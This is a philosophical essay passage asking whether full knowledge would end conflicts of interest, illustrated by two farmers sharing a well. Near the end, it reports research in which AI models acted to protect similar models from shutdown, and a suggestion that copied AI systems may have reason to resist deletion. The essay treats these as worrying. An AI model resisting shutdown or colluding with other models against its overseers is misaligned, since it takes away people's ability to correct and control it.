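- **Require informed people's preferences to match those facts exactly.** Everyone then agrees, but the theory is circular, because it was supposed to derive the facts from the preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to claiming that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe mathematical truths.

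The last option is a case of defining "informed" so that informed people cannot disagree.

### Imagining someone's life and caring about it

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, doubts that imagining oneself in another's place is the right exercise. He gives the example of Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and could not have been Cleopatra. She can pretend to be Cleopatra, but people often want different things from a story than from a life. Sue might find it more exciting to imagine being an addict who dies at 50, just after resolving to quit, than a contented accountant who lives to 80, but she would much rather live as the accountant.

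Adler therefore replaces empathy (imagining another person's point of view) with sympathy (caring about that person for their own sake). Sue can care about Cleopatra and ask which of two fates she would prefer for Cleopatra, without imagining being her. Adler takes the distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who points out that empathy is compatible with indifference and even sadism. Someone could imagine how frightened a child is at the edge of a well and do nothing to help. So even if Ann knows what it is like to be Ben, she may not want him to have the water.

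To compare two people, Adler asks a sympathetic spectator to judge which of them is better off. Unlike Harsanyi, he allows spectators to differ, so their rankings must somehow be combined. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine a rule that Adler has recommended, under which one life is at least as good as another only if every spectator ranks it at least as high. They object that this rule would make a vast number of lives incomparable.

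### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's *impartial observer* has an equal chance of becoming each member of society. She will also take on that person's tastes, so she should not judge a life by the tastes she has now. William Vickrey had already suggested a similar exercise in 1945, in which the observer does not know what income she will have but keeps her own tastes. John Rawls later described people choosing principles of justice behind a *veil of ignorance* that hides their own position. Unlike Harsanyi, he thought they should not use probabilities.

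Suppose Ann has a second income, so the last ten units of water matter less to her than to Ben. The numbers below are utilities based on the gambles each farmer would accept. For example, Ann's utility from an even split is 3 because she likes it as much as a two-thirds chance of all the water and a one-third chance of none.

| Outcome | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Observer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
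| **Ben takes all ten units** | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| **Each takes five** | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| **Ann takes all ten units** | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A rational observer with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben chooses the outcome with the highest average utility, so she gives all the water to Ben. Harsanyi concluded that one outcome is morally better than another if its average utility is higher.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, sets out what this conclusion requires. He assumes the standard theory of rational choice between gambles, and adds three conditions:

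- **Equal chance.** A person morally prefers one outcome to another exactly when she would prefer an equal chance of being anyone in it to an equal chance of being anyone in the other.
- **Consideration of others.** When the observer compares two lives that Ann might lead, she follows Ann's own preference. This is a form of the principle of acceptance.
- **Uniform extended preference.** All observers have the same extended preferences, including preferences between gambles over who to be.

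Without the last condition, Mongin derives only a theorem about many impartial observers, each with a different average. In the example, this is because Ann's choices do not fix the size of her utilities relative to Ben's. Multiplying hers by five gives 5, 15 and 20, which still represent every choice she would make. An observer who gives more weight to the differences between Ann's possible lives could use these larger numbers. The averages would then be 7.5 if Ben takes everything, 10.5 for an even split and 10 if Ann takes everything, so this observer would split the water. Both observers are impartial and respect what each farmer wants for themselves.

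Harsanyi defended uniformity with his argument from causes. Mongin replies that the argument shows at most that all observers would agree on how much satisfaction each life contains, not that they would all prefer the same life. He adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker. The two might understand both lives completely, agree on how satisfying each is, and each want to swap with the other. They would then have opposite extended preferences, though neither had made a mistake.

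Mongin also questions the assumption of equal chances. If the observer does not know who she will be, the rules of probability do not require her to think each person equally likely. Suppose an observer uses the utilities in the table but gives herself a 4/5 probability of being Ann. Her expected utility is 2.8 if Ben takes everything, 3.6 if they split the water and 3.2 if Ann takes everything, so she also prefers the split.

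### Finding out who one is

Suppose we grant all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Behind the veil, Ann and Ben agree that Ben should have the water, since this gives each of them an expected utility of 5.5. When the veil lifts, Ann learns that she is Ann and will get 1, when an even split would give her 3. She agreed because she might have been Ben, and she now knows that she isn't. Her values have not changed, and she didn't make a mistake behind the veil.

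Removing information creates a shared interest here because both farmers face the same gamble, and restoring the information ends that shared interest. The same happened to the farmers who stopped pooling their harvests when they heard the hail forecast, an example of the Hirshleifer effect. But those farmers really didn't know beforehand whose field the hail would hit, so they could have signed a binding contract. Ann has always known that she is Ann. She would have made the agreement only if she hadn't known, so she never made a promise that she could break. Some agreements would hold whether or not the farmers knew who they were. For example, if the only options were splitting the water and fouling the well, Ann and the other farmer would both choose the split.

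An observer behind the veil could know everything about the valley, including what Ann and Ben are each thinking, except indexical information such as "I am Ann". A fully informed Ann has this information, so the observer's choice is not evidence of what a fully informed Ann would want. Adler adds that people need to know about themselves to have well-informed preferences. Someone might revise a preference after learning that her parents had indoctrinated her into it, but she could not learn this behind a veil that hid her own history.

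A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the observer describes what is fair, and that Harsanyi never meant her to predict what informed people would want. Harsanyi distinguished people's moral preferences from their personal ones, and Mongin's version of the theorem gives everyone both kinds. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) likewise defends the observer as a way of expressing ethical impartiality. Ann can therefore accept that it would be fair for Ben to have the water and still want it for herself.

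This is a good defence of Harsanyi's ethics, but it leaves the impartial observer argument unable to support the idea that knowledge ends conflict. Whether Ann lets Ben have the water depends on how much she cares about fairness. Even if both farmers cared only about fairness, they could still conflict if they used different scales for Ann's utility, because one would want Ben to have all the water and the other would want to split it.

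## Goods that people cannot compete for

Ann and Ben are quarrelling over water, and neither can use what the other has pumped. Some philosophers have thought that people fight over such things because they overrate them. On this view, people who understood what is truly good would mostly want knowledge, friendship or virtue, which one person can have without taking them from anyone else. Economists call a good *non-rival* if one person's use of it leaves as much for others. A geometrical proof is non-rival, because Ben can understand it as well after Ann has.

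If this is right, it fills a gap in the convergence thesis, since people with matching desires can still be rivals. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves are in conflict, while two people who each want to understand geometry have no reason to compete.

### From Socrates to Spinoza

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses what is worse for them. Everyone wants what is good, so people who choose badly must have misjudged their options, perhaps because a nearby pleasure looks larger than a distant one. Philosophers call this view Socratic intellectualism. It does not by itself imply that well-informed people will be in harmony, because someone who knows exactly what is good for him might just be a more effective rival. To reach that conclusion, Plato's Socrates also needs the claim that people who wrong others damage their own souls,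 and so lose more than they gain.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, in his *Ethics*, was less confident that knowledge is enough. He observed that people often see what is better for them and still follow what is worse. Lin (2010), in *The Power of Reason in Spinoza*, explains that on Spinoza's view reason can restrain the passions only under certain conditions, which depend partly on luck. But Spinoza did think that people would not conflict as far as they lived by reason. His argument runs through propositions 33 to 37 of Part IV:

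1. Passions are emotions that outside causes produce in us. They make people differ from one another, and make the same person differ from one day to the next.
2. Passions can therefore set people against each other. Paul may hate Peter, for example, because Peter alone has something that Paul loves.
3. When people act on reason, their actions follow from human nature alone, which they all share. They therefore agree in nature, and do what is good for human nature and so for each human being.
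4. What rational people want most is to understand, and the highest kind of understanding is knowledge of God, whom Spinoza identifies with nature as a whole. Everyone can enjoy this good equally.
5. Rational people therefore want for others the good they want for themselves. They also gain by it, since nothing is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason.

Spinoza thought it was no accident that the highest good can be shared. According to Lin, he believed every mind already contains an adequate idea of God's essence, though the passions overwhelm it in most minds.

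### Being alike and being opposed

The third step is the weakest. People might "agree in nature" by having the same characteristics or by having compatible aims, and Spinoza argues from the first kind of agreement but needs the second. Having the same characteristics can put people in conflict, as when Ann and Ben both need the same water. If Ben could live on seawater, they would be less alike but would have less reason to quarrel.

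Spinoza saw this difficulty and tried to answer it in a note. Suppose Peter and Paul love the same thing, and Peter has it. Spinoza says they are at odds because of a difference between them, not because of their shared love. Peter thinks of the thing as his, and Paul thinks of it as lost.

This does not help with the conflict over the well. Before either of them has pumped, Ann and Ben both need the last ten units and neither has them. They don't differ in the way Peter and Paul do, yet they are still opposed. Even in Peter and Paul's case, reasoning could not remove the difference, because only one of them can have the thing, however well they reason.

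A better defence of Spinoza is that wanting the water is itself the mistake. Lin explains that Spinoza thought it irrational to love external things such as wealth, honour and sensual pleasure, because getting them depends on fortune. He traced all enmity to love for things that nobody can fully possess. If Ann loved only understanding, she would have no reason to envy Ben for his barley.

Even people who love the right things need water. Spinoza held that each person strives to stay in existence, and that a human body survives only while its parts keep up a certain pattern of motion, which they cannot do for long without food and drink. He also thought money and pleasure are obstacles only when people seek them for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. Ann and Ben could therefore both be rational and still want the same water, each as a means to a life of study.

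Spinoza recommends that a wise person enjoy good food, green plants, music and the theatre, as long as this does not injure anyone else. He would not need this condition if a wise person's enjoyment could never harm anyone else.

The philosopher C. D. Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, concluded that Spinoza's distinction between competitive and non-competitive goods "cannot, in the end, be maintained". The distinction holds for understanding itself, since Ann can understand a proof without taking anything from Ben. But people need years of food, shelter and leisure to become good at geometry, and they can compete for those.

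### Green's argument from a lasting good

T. H. Green reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Spinoza began with what human beings have in common, while Green, in *Prolegomena to Ethics*, began with what a person wants for herself. The book appeared in 1883, a year after his death, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can step back from their desires and ask what would satisfy them on the whole.
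2. A series of pleasures cannot do this, because each pleasure is over before the next begins. Someone who enjoys a pleasure for the thousandth time is no closer to lasting satisfaction than she was the first time.
3. People therefore look for a good that lasts. Since they know they will die, they can think of their good as lasting only if they identify with a family, a nation, a church or some other group that will outlive them.
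4. A person's own lasting good is therefore also the good of other people, and someone who pursues it does not separate what is good for herself from what is good for them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* describes this interest in others as a kind of substitute for immortality. An earlier version of the entry (2003) adds that, on Green's view, people gradually discover that no purely private object can make them truly happy.

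Green identified the lasting good as self-realisation, the fulfilment of human capabilities. One of his examples is a man who devotes himself to improving a town's sanitation. The man wants his neighbours to be healthy so that they can make something of their lives, and he counts their doing so as part of his own good.

Green concluded that people can avoid all competition only by pursuing the will to be good, a settled disposition to make the best of humanity in oneself and in others. He thought this good was more than non-rival, because each person who comes closer to it helps everyone else do the same. He wrote that social life will remain a kind of war as long as people pursue objects that only some of them can get.

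Green's argument helps explain why people care about what happens after they die. But on this argument, they need to identify only with *some* group that will outlast them, and groups can be rivals. Ann might find her lasting good in her family and Ben in his, and each might then fight harder for the water than they would for themselves alone.

Green's examples include a warrior who gives his life so that his tribe can take land from its neighbours. Green thought the warrior might be as devoted to others as a missionary who dies spreading the gospel, but had an inadequate idea of the common good. He expected people to improve this idea by including more of humanity in it as they dealt more with one another. Where they had been slow to do so, he blamed private interests, such as those that led Americans to defend slavery after declaring all men equal.

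History may have gone partly as Green describes, but the wish for a lasting good does not explain why it would. A tribe can outlive its members without including its neighbours. Green would reply that land cannot give lasting satisfaction, because possessions only supply the means to more pleasures. But he also insisted, against philosophers who thought all desire is for pleasure, that people want many other things for their own sake. Ann may want the farm to stay in her family for centuries, and not for any pleasure it will bring her. This is a lasting goal, but Ben's family cannot share it.

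These steps do not rely on Green's further belief that persons are not ultimately separate because all minds belong to one eternal consciousness.

### Sidgwick's objection

Green's best-known critic, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, argued in *Green's Ethics* (*Mind*, 1884) that Green had no clear and consistent idea of the good. One of his targets was Green's portrait of a just man. Before this man does something for himself or a friend, he asks whether the benefit would come at anyone else's expense, even that of a stranger or someone he dislikes. He would have no reason to ask this if one person's good could never come at the expense of another's.

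Green could say that the just man gives up only an apparent good, but then it is hard to see why taking it would have harmed anyone else. If the water is not truly good for Ann, it is not truly good for Ben either, and she does not wrong him by pumping it all.

Sidgwick's objection leaves Green with two options. The first is to take a broad view of the good, which includes science, art, health and the development of human abilities in general. Much of the *Prolegomena* reads this way. But people compete for the time, money and teaching they need to develop their abilities. Green says that a sanitary reformer and a scholar writing a difficult book may both be pursuing the common good, and the two could easily want the same public grant.

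Green denies that the privileged few lose out in proportion as society becomes more equal, but he concedes that they will develop "the special qualities of command" less highly. He thinks the abilities people gain by living as equals make up for this. He may be right, but an aristocrat who has spent his life learning to command has still lost something that Green counts as a human capability.

Alternatively, Green can take the narrow view that only the good will is truly good. People cannot compete for a good will, but this view leaves out most of what they need, including food, health and education. It also leaves a person of good will with very little to do. Green describes the good will as devotion to an ideal of mutual service, and people can serve one another only if something besides good will is worth providing.

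Green tried to prevent this misreading by explaining that a good will is the will of a good workman, father or citizen, not one preoccupied with its own goodness. This ideal is more attractive, but good workmen and fathers care about houses and dinners, so it commits him again to the broad view, in which people can compete for goods.

Sidgwick also asked how Green could derive his moral ideal from his metaphysics. If self-realisation means realising a divine principle within us, it is unclear what perfection we could aim at except greater knowledge. Green's highest good would then be much like Spinoza's, though Green treated knowledge as subordinate.

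The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether there are any goods that a person can enjoy only if everyone else does too, and whether such goods could make up the whole of anyone's good. It finds it more plausible that each person's good partly overlaps with the good of others.

### Whether one person's improvement improves others

A defender of Green could answer Sidgwick by extending Green's claim about the good will to human abilities in general, so that whenever one person improves, others do too. This is often true. If Ann becomes more patient or learns more about soil, Ben has a better neighbour and can learn from her. But two people can benefit from each other's improvement and still have conflicting interests.

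Suppose an agricultural college offers one free place to the valley's two farmers, and whoever takes it will come home and teach the other. The numbers measure how far each farmer's abilities develop.

| Who takes the place | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 10 | 4 |
| **Ben** | 4 | 10 |
| **Neither** | 0 | 0 |

Ben is better off if Ann goes than if nobody does, as this defence of Green would predict. But he is even better off if he goes himself, so they both want the place. The conflict would disappear only if each farmer gained as much from the other's education as from their own. This may be nearly true of a few achievements. For example, if two people have no language in common, they can talk equally well whichever of them learns the other's. But people usually gain more from their own education than from a neighbour's.

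John Stuart Mill hoped to reconcile people's interests in a related way. *Bentham, Mill and Green on the nature of the good* (Dimova-Cookson, 2003) describes Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures as a way to avoid conflict between one person's good and society's. Mill thought that people who enjoy using their higher faculties are more likely to benefit others, because a person of noble character takes pleasure in doing good. He also wanted education to create an "indissoluble association" in everyone's mind between their own happiness and the good of the whole.

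Such an education might work, but it would do so by training people's attachments. A person without it would not necessarily be ignorant of anything, so its success would not show that knowledge brings people's interests together. Dimova-Cookson observes that Bentham, Mill and Green all preferred to prevent conflicts between personal and common good, and argues that a theory of the good must also deal with the conflicts that remain.

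### What it takes to enjoy a shared good

Green thought that people need material things before they can pursue higher ones, because nobody can reflect on living well until they have some relief from the struggle to live at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also campaigned for state-funded schools and supported shorter working hours, public health laws and help for farm workers to buy land. He held that the state cannot make people good but should maintain the conditions they need to develop. However, taxpayers have to pay for the schools, and the interests of a taxpayer who would rather spend the money on his own children's education conflict with those of the parents whose children would attend them.

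Shareable goods also have limits. People who want knowledge in order to understand something can share it without loss, but people who want it for an advantage sometimes can't, like the trader who profited from secret news about the harvest. Friends can share a friendship without either having less of it, but an evening spent with one friend is not available for another. Even generous people can have opposing preferences. If Ann most wants Ben to have all the water and Ben most wants Ann to have it, they rank the outcomes in opposite orders, just as they did when each wanted it for themselves.

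People who come to care more about shareable goods may still have less to fight over, because they need less of everything else. Suppose Ann and Ben each wanted all ten units partly to outdo the other, but lose interest in that once they start studying the herons together. If each now needs only four units to feed a household, ten are enough. But however wise they become, they will be two units short in a drier year that leaves only six.

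## Whether self-interest survives scrutiny of the self

When the well is two units short, Ann cares whether she or Ben goes without. Some philosophers think this preference rests on a mistake about what she is. If the boundary between Ann and Ben is superficial or does not exist, the fact that the water would be hers is a poor reason for her to want it. The strong thesis, that conflict between fully informed agents is incoherent, depends on an argument of this kind.

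### What being the same person consists in

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defended *reductionism about personal identity*, the view that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections. He compared people with nations. A person exists, but not as a soul or any other separate thing that owns her experiences, just as France exists but not separately from its citizens and territory. On this view, someone who knew everything about a person's brain and body, and about how her thoughts, memories and plans are related, would have no further fact to learn about whether she is still the same person.

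Parfit drew some of his evidence from patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. In his simplified version of the tests, a patient looks at a screen that is half red and half blue. When asked which is the only colour he can see, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. Parfit then imagined dividing his own mind for ten minutes during a physics exam, to try a different calculation with each half and afterwards write out the better one. For those ten minutes he would have two streams of thought, and in each he would be unaware of the other. The thoughts in one stream can't be united by being his, because the thoughts in the other stream are his too. Parfit concluded that a single awareness of several experiences is enough to unite them, and that we don't need an owner to explain their unity.

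In their teaching notes *Can you be selfish without a self?*, Moore and Gottlieb summarize another of Parfit's arguments, which involves a range of imaginary operations. The mildest changes a few of your memories and cells, and the most drastic leaves someone with nothing of your body or mind. You survive the mildest and not the most drastic, but no step in between seems to be the one at which you cease to exist. For some of the operations in the middle, the question "will that be me?" has no true answer. Yet whether you should be specially concerned about the patient still seems a real question, so identity cannot be what makes your future matter to you.

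Parfit thought two relations matter instead. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of these links. Suppose two days from now you will remember only what happens to you tomorrow. The chain will be unbroken, because each day you will remember something from the day before, but most people would deeply regret losing every other memory. So connectedness, which comes in degrees, matters as well as continuity.

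### From a shallower self to weaker self-concern

Reductionists disagree about what this means for self-interest. According to what Parfit called the *Extreme Claim*, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. John Perry held a version of it. On this view, if Ann can prevent a pain, she has a reason to do so whoever will feel it, and learning that she will feel it herself gives her no further reason. According to the *Moderate Claim*, connectedness and continuity do give her a reason for special concern about her own future.

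Parfit found no argument that refuted either claim. Someone who has always thought that only a deep, separate self could justify self-concern can conclude, on learning that there is no such self, that nothing justifies it. Parfit had once replied that psychological continuity could still matter without a deep self, as the moon may dominate the sky after sunset. He later conceded that an opponent could answer that night is still not day, and so continuity does not replace the deep self.

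Parfit was more confident of a narrower argument. The standard theory of self-interest tells people to care equally about every part of their future. But Ann has far fewer direct connections with herself in forty years than with herself tomorrow. Since connectedness is one of her two reasons for caring about her future, it cannot be irrational for her to care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow. A defender of the standard theory might say that all parts of her future are equally hers. Parfit replied that the birds outside his window were as much his relatives as his children were, in the sense that they shared an ancestor with him, but this did not entitle them to the same inheritance.

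This argument compares Ann with her later self and leaves Ben out. In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb extend the argument to other people, who are also related to each other by shared memories and feelings that resemble the links between the stages of one life. If such links justify Ann's special concern for her later self, they also make the line between that self and other people less sharp.

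In *Subjective Prudential Value*, Dufner (2011) gives an example that draws on both steps. Suppose you could cheat your brother, to whom you have always been close, out of some household items your parents will leave in a few decades. According to Dufner, people are less inclined to think this plot rational, even from a selfish point of view, than the usual examples of secret cheating. You are only loosely connected to the self who would enjoy the items, and your brother has helped make you who you are. Dufner concludes that self-interest and morality conflict less than philosophers have assumed, though they can still conflict.

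### The foot's pain and the hand's

The Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva made a bolder argument in about the eighth century, from the doctrine that there is no self. In the verses that Moore and Gottlieb quote, he answers a series of excuses. Applied to Ann and Ben, the argument goes like this:

1. Ann and Ben are alike in not wanting to suffer.
2. Ann may say that she need not protect Ben, because his suffering doesn't hurt her. But her own future suffering doesn't hurt her now either, and she guards against that.
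3. She may say that *she* will be the one to feel it. Śāntideva calls this an error, because one being dies and another is born.
4. She may say that whoever suffers should deal with it. But then a hand would have no reason to protect a foot.
5. A series or an army is not a real thing in addition to its members, and neither is a person. So suffering has no owner, and Ann cannot give her own more weight because it is hers.

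If this argument works, Ann should treat Ben's suffering and her own future suffering alike. But she could do that by caring about neither and living for the moment. To rule this out, Śāntideva needs the premise that suffering is bad whoever feels it, which an egoist would deny and which does not follow from the absence of a self. In Moore and Gottlieb's summary, the argument starts from your reason to avoid *your own* suffering, and it is unclear what remains of that reason if no suffering belongs to anyone.

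A hand and a foot also differ from two farmers, because one organism depends on both. Moore and Gottlieb discuss a modern reply to Parfit that also applies to Śāntideva. It says that the self may be a biological reality that holds up in all the situations people actually face, even if imaginary machines and operations would blur it. Parfit answered that evolution would have made animals look after themselves whether or not this was justified, so the fact that we all do it is no evidence that it is. That is correct, but the reply raises the separate question of why a theory of rational action should have to cover situations that may be impossible.

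### How much concern would end a conflict

If we accept the Moderate Claim and extend it to other people, each farmer maximizes their own welfare plus the other's welfare multiplied by a weight, *c*, that reflects how closely the two are connected. They are egoists if *c* is 0 and utilitarians if it is 1. A dealer has one pump left, which would be worth 10 to Ann and 12 to Ben.

If Ann gets the pump, her total is 10, and if Ben gets it, her total is 12*c*. So she prefers that Ben have it only if *c* is above about 0.83. Ben always prefers to have it himself, because 10*c* is never more than 12. At any weight below about 0.83, each wants the pump for themselves.

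If Ann gave Ben's welfare a weight of 0.5, she would be a very generous neighbour, willing to give up 10 units of her own welfare to bring him 21. She would still compete with him for the pump. If the pump were worth 10 units to each of them, they would compete at every weight below 1.

Partial concern achieves more when people can share. Ann could take all of the last ten units of water and harvest 10 sacks, or split the water with Ben so that each harvests 6. She prefers the split if 6 + 6*c* is greater than 10, which means a weight *c* above two-thirds, and the same is true of Ben. Above that weight they agree on the best outcome, though they still disagree about who should have the water if they can't split it.

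Weaker ties to her later self can also make Ann more willing to let Ben have the pump. Suppose it will arrive in thirty years, and Ann discounts her own welfare at that distance by 20 percent, Dufner's illustrative figure. The pump is then worth 8 to her, and she lets Ben have it if *c* is above two-thirds. But Ben will also change over thirty years. If Ann's connection to him fades by the same 20 percent, his benefit of 12 falls to 9.6, and the threshold returns to 0.83.

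The quarrel over the well is also about this year's harvest. Parfit noted that our connections to ourselves next month are almost as strong as those to ourselves tomorrow, so their fading over time hardly affects the quarrel.

### Caring less about oneself without caring more about others

When Parfit believed in a deep self, his life seemed to him like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. After he became a reductionist, the walls disappeared, and he found that he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others. Someone could undergo either of these changes without the other.

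The argument in Labukt's *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem* (2025) would lead only to the loss of self-concern. Suppose a demon will scan your body harmlessly and build a perfect copy of you on Mars from new matter. He will make one of you as happy as possible and the other as unhappy as possible, and you choose which is which. Labukt finds it hard to believe that you should decide by tossing a coin, and concludes that you have little or no selfish reason to care about a copy made of new matter.

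But the body replaces its own matter too. One study found that proteins in the human brain turn over at a rate that would replace half of them in about 20 days. Labukt argues that it makes no difference whether the replacement happens all at once or molecule by molecule, in a tenth of a second or over several months. If so, you have very little selfish reason to care what happens to you a year from now.

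Labukt expects most readers to find this hard to believe and asks only that they treat it as a serious possibility. Even if it is true, it gives Ann no new reason to care about Ben. It weakens her selfish reasons, so any impartial reasons she already has become stronger by comparison. If she has none, she becomes a more short-sighted egoist. Labukt also worries that people who force themselves to care less about their own distant future may come to care less about other people's.

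Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, also disputed the practical conclusions Parfit drew from reductionism and rejected his case for a more impersonal ethics.

An egoist can also state her aims without believing in a deep self. Parfit explained that a reductionist can accept truths such as "I am Derek Parfit", because a thought can refer to itself. Ann can likewise want the water for whoever's life contains *this very thought*, without any false belief about souls, and Ben can have a matching aim. Perry's version of the Extreme Claim also allows rivalry, since it makes an exception for pain that would interfere with a person's present projects. If Ann's project is to bring in a good crop, she can fight for the water without special concern for her future pleasures.

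### One subject or a new one every moment

Most people assume that each person is a single subject of experience who lasts a lifetime and is distinct from everyone else. Philosophers call this *closed individualism*. According to *empty individualism*, each subject lasts only a moment, and a life is a series of such subjects. According to *open individualism*, there is only one subject, and it has everyone's experiences.

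The philosopher Daniel Kolak introduced the term "open individualism" in 2004, but Arnold Zuboff had defended a similar view in 1990. Kolak compares people to the oceans, which have different names and borders although their water is connected. Ann is not aware of Ben's experiences, but Zuboff points out that a person with a divided brain might have two sets of experiences, neither of which includes awareness of the other.

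Qualia Computing's *Ontological Qualia* (2015) argues that a selfish person who wants to survive should take questions about personal identity seriously, although people usually care more about whether they will exist in the future than about who else they might be. If open individualism is true, Ben's welfare is as much Ann's as her own is, so the weight *c* is 1 and she should let Ben have the pump. The egoists' quarrel over one seat is also confused in that case, because the same subject will watch the game whoever goes. Kolak therefore thought self-interest and morality would no longer compete.

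If open individualism were true, it would be the best support for the strong thesis. Garrett Thomson replied to Kolak that difficulties for the ordinary view do not show that there is exactly one subject. Subjects may not be the kind of thing that can be counted.

Two people who both believed that everyone is the same subject could also disagree about what would be good for that subject. Harsanyi's impartial observer had an equal chance of living each life, and the single subject is certain to live them all, so many of the same disputes arise. Ann might think the subject is best off if none of its lives is very bad, and Ben might think it is best off with the largest total well-being. Kolak himself considered a well-off person asked to shelter a poor family, and held that their being the same subject would not settle what to do.

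Empty individualism has different consequences for an egoist. If Ann is a subject that lasts only a moment, she has no selfish reason either to want next month's harvest or to give it away. Some people think the open and empty views describe the same facts in different words. If they are right, an egoist cannot use those facts to decide whether to care about everyone's future or nobody's.

### Egoists who are unsure what they are

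*An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity* argues that an egoist has a stake in everyone's welfare even if open individualism is only possibly true. This online essay is a weak source, since its writer calls it speculative and the discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against work that relies on language models. But its argument is simple enough to assess. No experience could show Ann whether the closed or the open view is true, so she should give the open view a probability above zero. Rational agents weigh outcomes by their probability, so she should count Ben's welfare as possibly her own.

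Suppose Ann gives the open view a probability of 0.1 and the closed view 0.9. This has the same effect as setting *c* to 0.1. The pump is worth 10 to her if she gets it and an expected 1.2 if Ben does, so she still wants it. But she would refuse to gain 10 by imposing a loss of 1 on each of 200 people, because she would count their losses as an expected loss of 20. The essay similarly concludes that everyday self-interest remains reasonable but extreme exploitation does not.

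The conclusion depends on how large the probability is, and the argument includes no estimate of it. A hypothesis can be impossible to refute from experience and still be very unlikely. Another argument in the essay is that nobody can be certain that their experience will end, because nobody could be there to find out. But Ann can be practically certain that there will be weather in the valley after her death, although she can never check.

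*Perdurantism* is the view that a person is spread out over time, with different parts at different times. *Perdurantism, Fecklessness + the Veil* argues that people who hold this view are behind a kind of veil of ignorance, which gives them more self-interested reason to be impartial.

Such arguments are about agents who don't know what they are, so the arguments don't show what fully informed agents would want. If Ann learned that closed individualism is true, she would lose the stake in Ben's welfare that her uncertainty gave her.

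### Self-interest for minds that can be copied

The boundary of the self matters more in practice for AI systems than for people, because engineers can copy, merge and restart AI systems. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes a theory of self-interest for both. The theory treats identity as a pattern of information, including memories, relationships and traits, that several beings can carry to different degrees. Under this theory, an agent should maximize the sum of *c* × *w*, where *w* is a being's wellbeing and *c* is the share of the agent's pattern that the being carries. The theory divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among the beings that carry it, so a private memory counts for more than knowledge that millions share.

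Hendrycks estimates these shares for a representative person, using factors such as time spent together and how distinctive the shared experiences are. The last two columns below, calculated from those estimates, show each share relative to the person's own share, and how much the pump would have to be worth to someone else before Ann, who values it at 10, would rather they had it.

| Who might get the pump | Share of Ann's pattern | Relative to Ann's own share | What it must be worth to them |
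|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0.577 | 1 | – |
| **Her spouse** | 0.093 | 0.16 | 62 |
| **Her only child** | 0.085 | 0.15 | 68 |
| **A close AI companion, if sentient** | 0.070 | 0.12 | 82 |
| **Her best friend** | 0.020 | 0.035 | 290 |
| **A colleague** | 0.0026 | 0.0045 | 2,200 |
| **A stranger from her own culture** | 0.0000000000075 | 0.000000000013 | 770 billion |

Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative and some of the inputs informed guesses. But even the figure for a spouse is far below 0.83, so the estimates would have to be badly wrong for Eigenism to end ordinary conflicts of interest, and Hendrycks does not expect it to. In the theory, morality serves to sustain cooperation among agents whose interests only partly coincide, and its main claims include "Struggle over resources is permanent."

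Exact copies are an exception. If two copies of an AI system carry the same pattern and nobody else does, each has half the credit. Each copy therefore gives the other's wellbeing as much weight as its own, and they share an interest. Suppose they then run separately until a tenth of each one's pattern is private. Each now gives itself a weight of 0.55 and the other 0.45. It therefore values the other's wellbeing about 0.82 times as much as its own, so the two would compete for a good worth 10 to one and 12 to the other. Hendrycks also expects copies to drift apart, and warns that one left running for long enough may have a reason to resist deletion. Whether similar agents should expect each other to make the same choices is a separate question about bargaining.

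Hendrycks hopes to use this theory to make AI systems safer through "identity engineering". If an AI system shares years of private history with a person, part of its pattern exists only in that person, so harming them would damage its own interests. Because the proposal gives the system new connections, its success would not show that knowledge alone brings interests together. The new connections might also create rivalries. An AI system with close ties to Ann and almost none to Ben would want Ann to have the water. Hendrycks argues that systems with ties to different people would unite against an attack on humanity as a whole, but they could still take sides when those people quarrel.

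The proposal also requires AI systems to care about others in proportion to connectedness. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable systems will come to do so, and cites research in which AI models acted to protect similar models from being shut down. If that is an early sign of this kind of concern, it is not entirely reassuring, because the models sided with each other against the people trying to shut them down.

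### Telling a model which system it is

Experiments suggest that an AI model's conception of itself can affect its behaviour. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), a 2026 study by Douglas and colleagues found that different framings of a model's identity can change its behaviour and its reports about itself. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, a forum post, reports that the behaviour of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, shifted broadly after it was trained to claim to be an artificial general intelligence. That experiment used only 20 test conversations for each version of the model.

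*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four widely used models with about 20,000 queries in five studies. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of their competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers queried the models through developer interfaces (APIs), where the models often did not clearly recognize themselves.

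The researchers then told some models which model they were and convinced others that they were a competitor. The preference followed the assigned identity. Word associations are very different from conflicts over resources, but accurate information about their identity made the correctly named models more partial.

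## Whether reflection brings people and AI systems closer in values

No person or AI system is fully informed. But people learn, argue and change their minds, and newer AI models generally know more than older ones. If knowledge tends to make values more similar, there should already be some sign of it.

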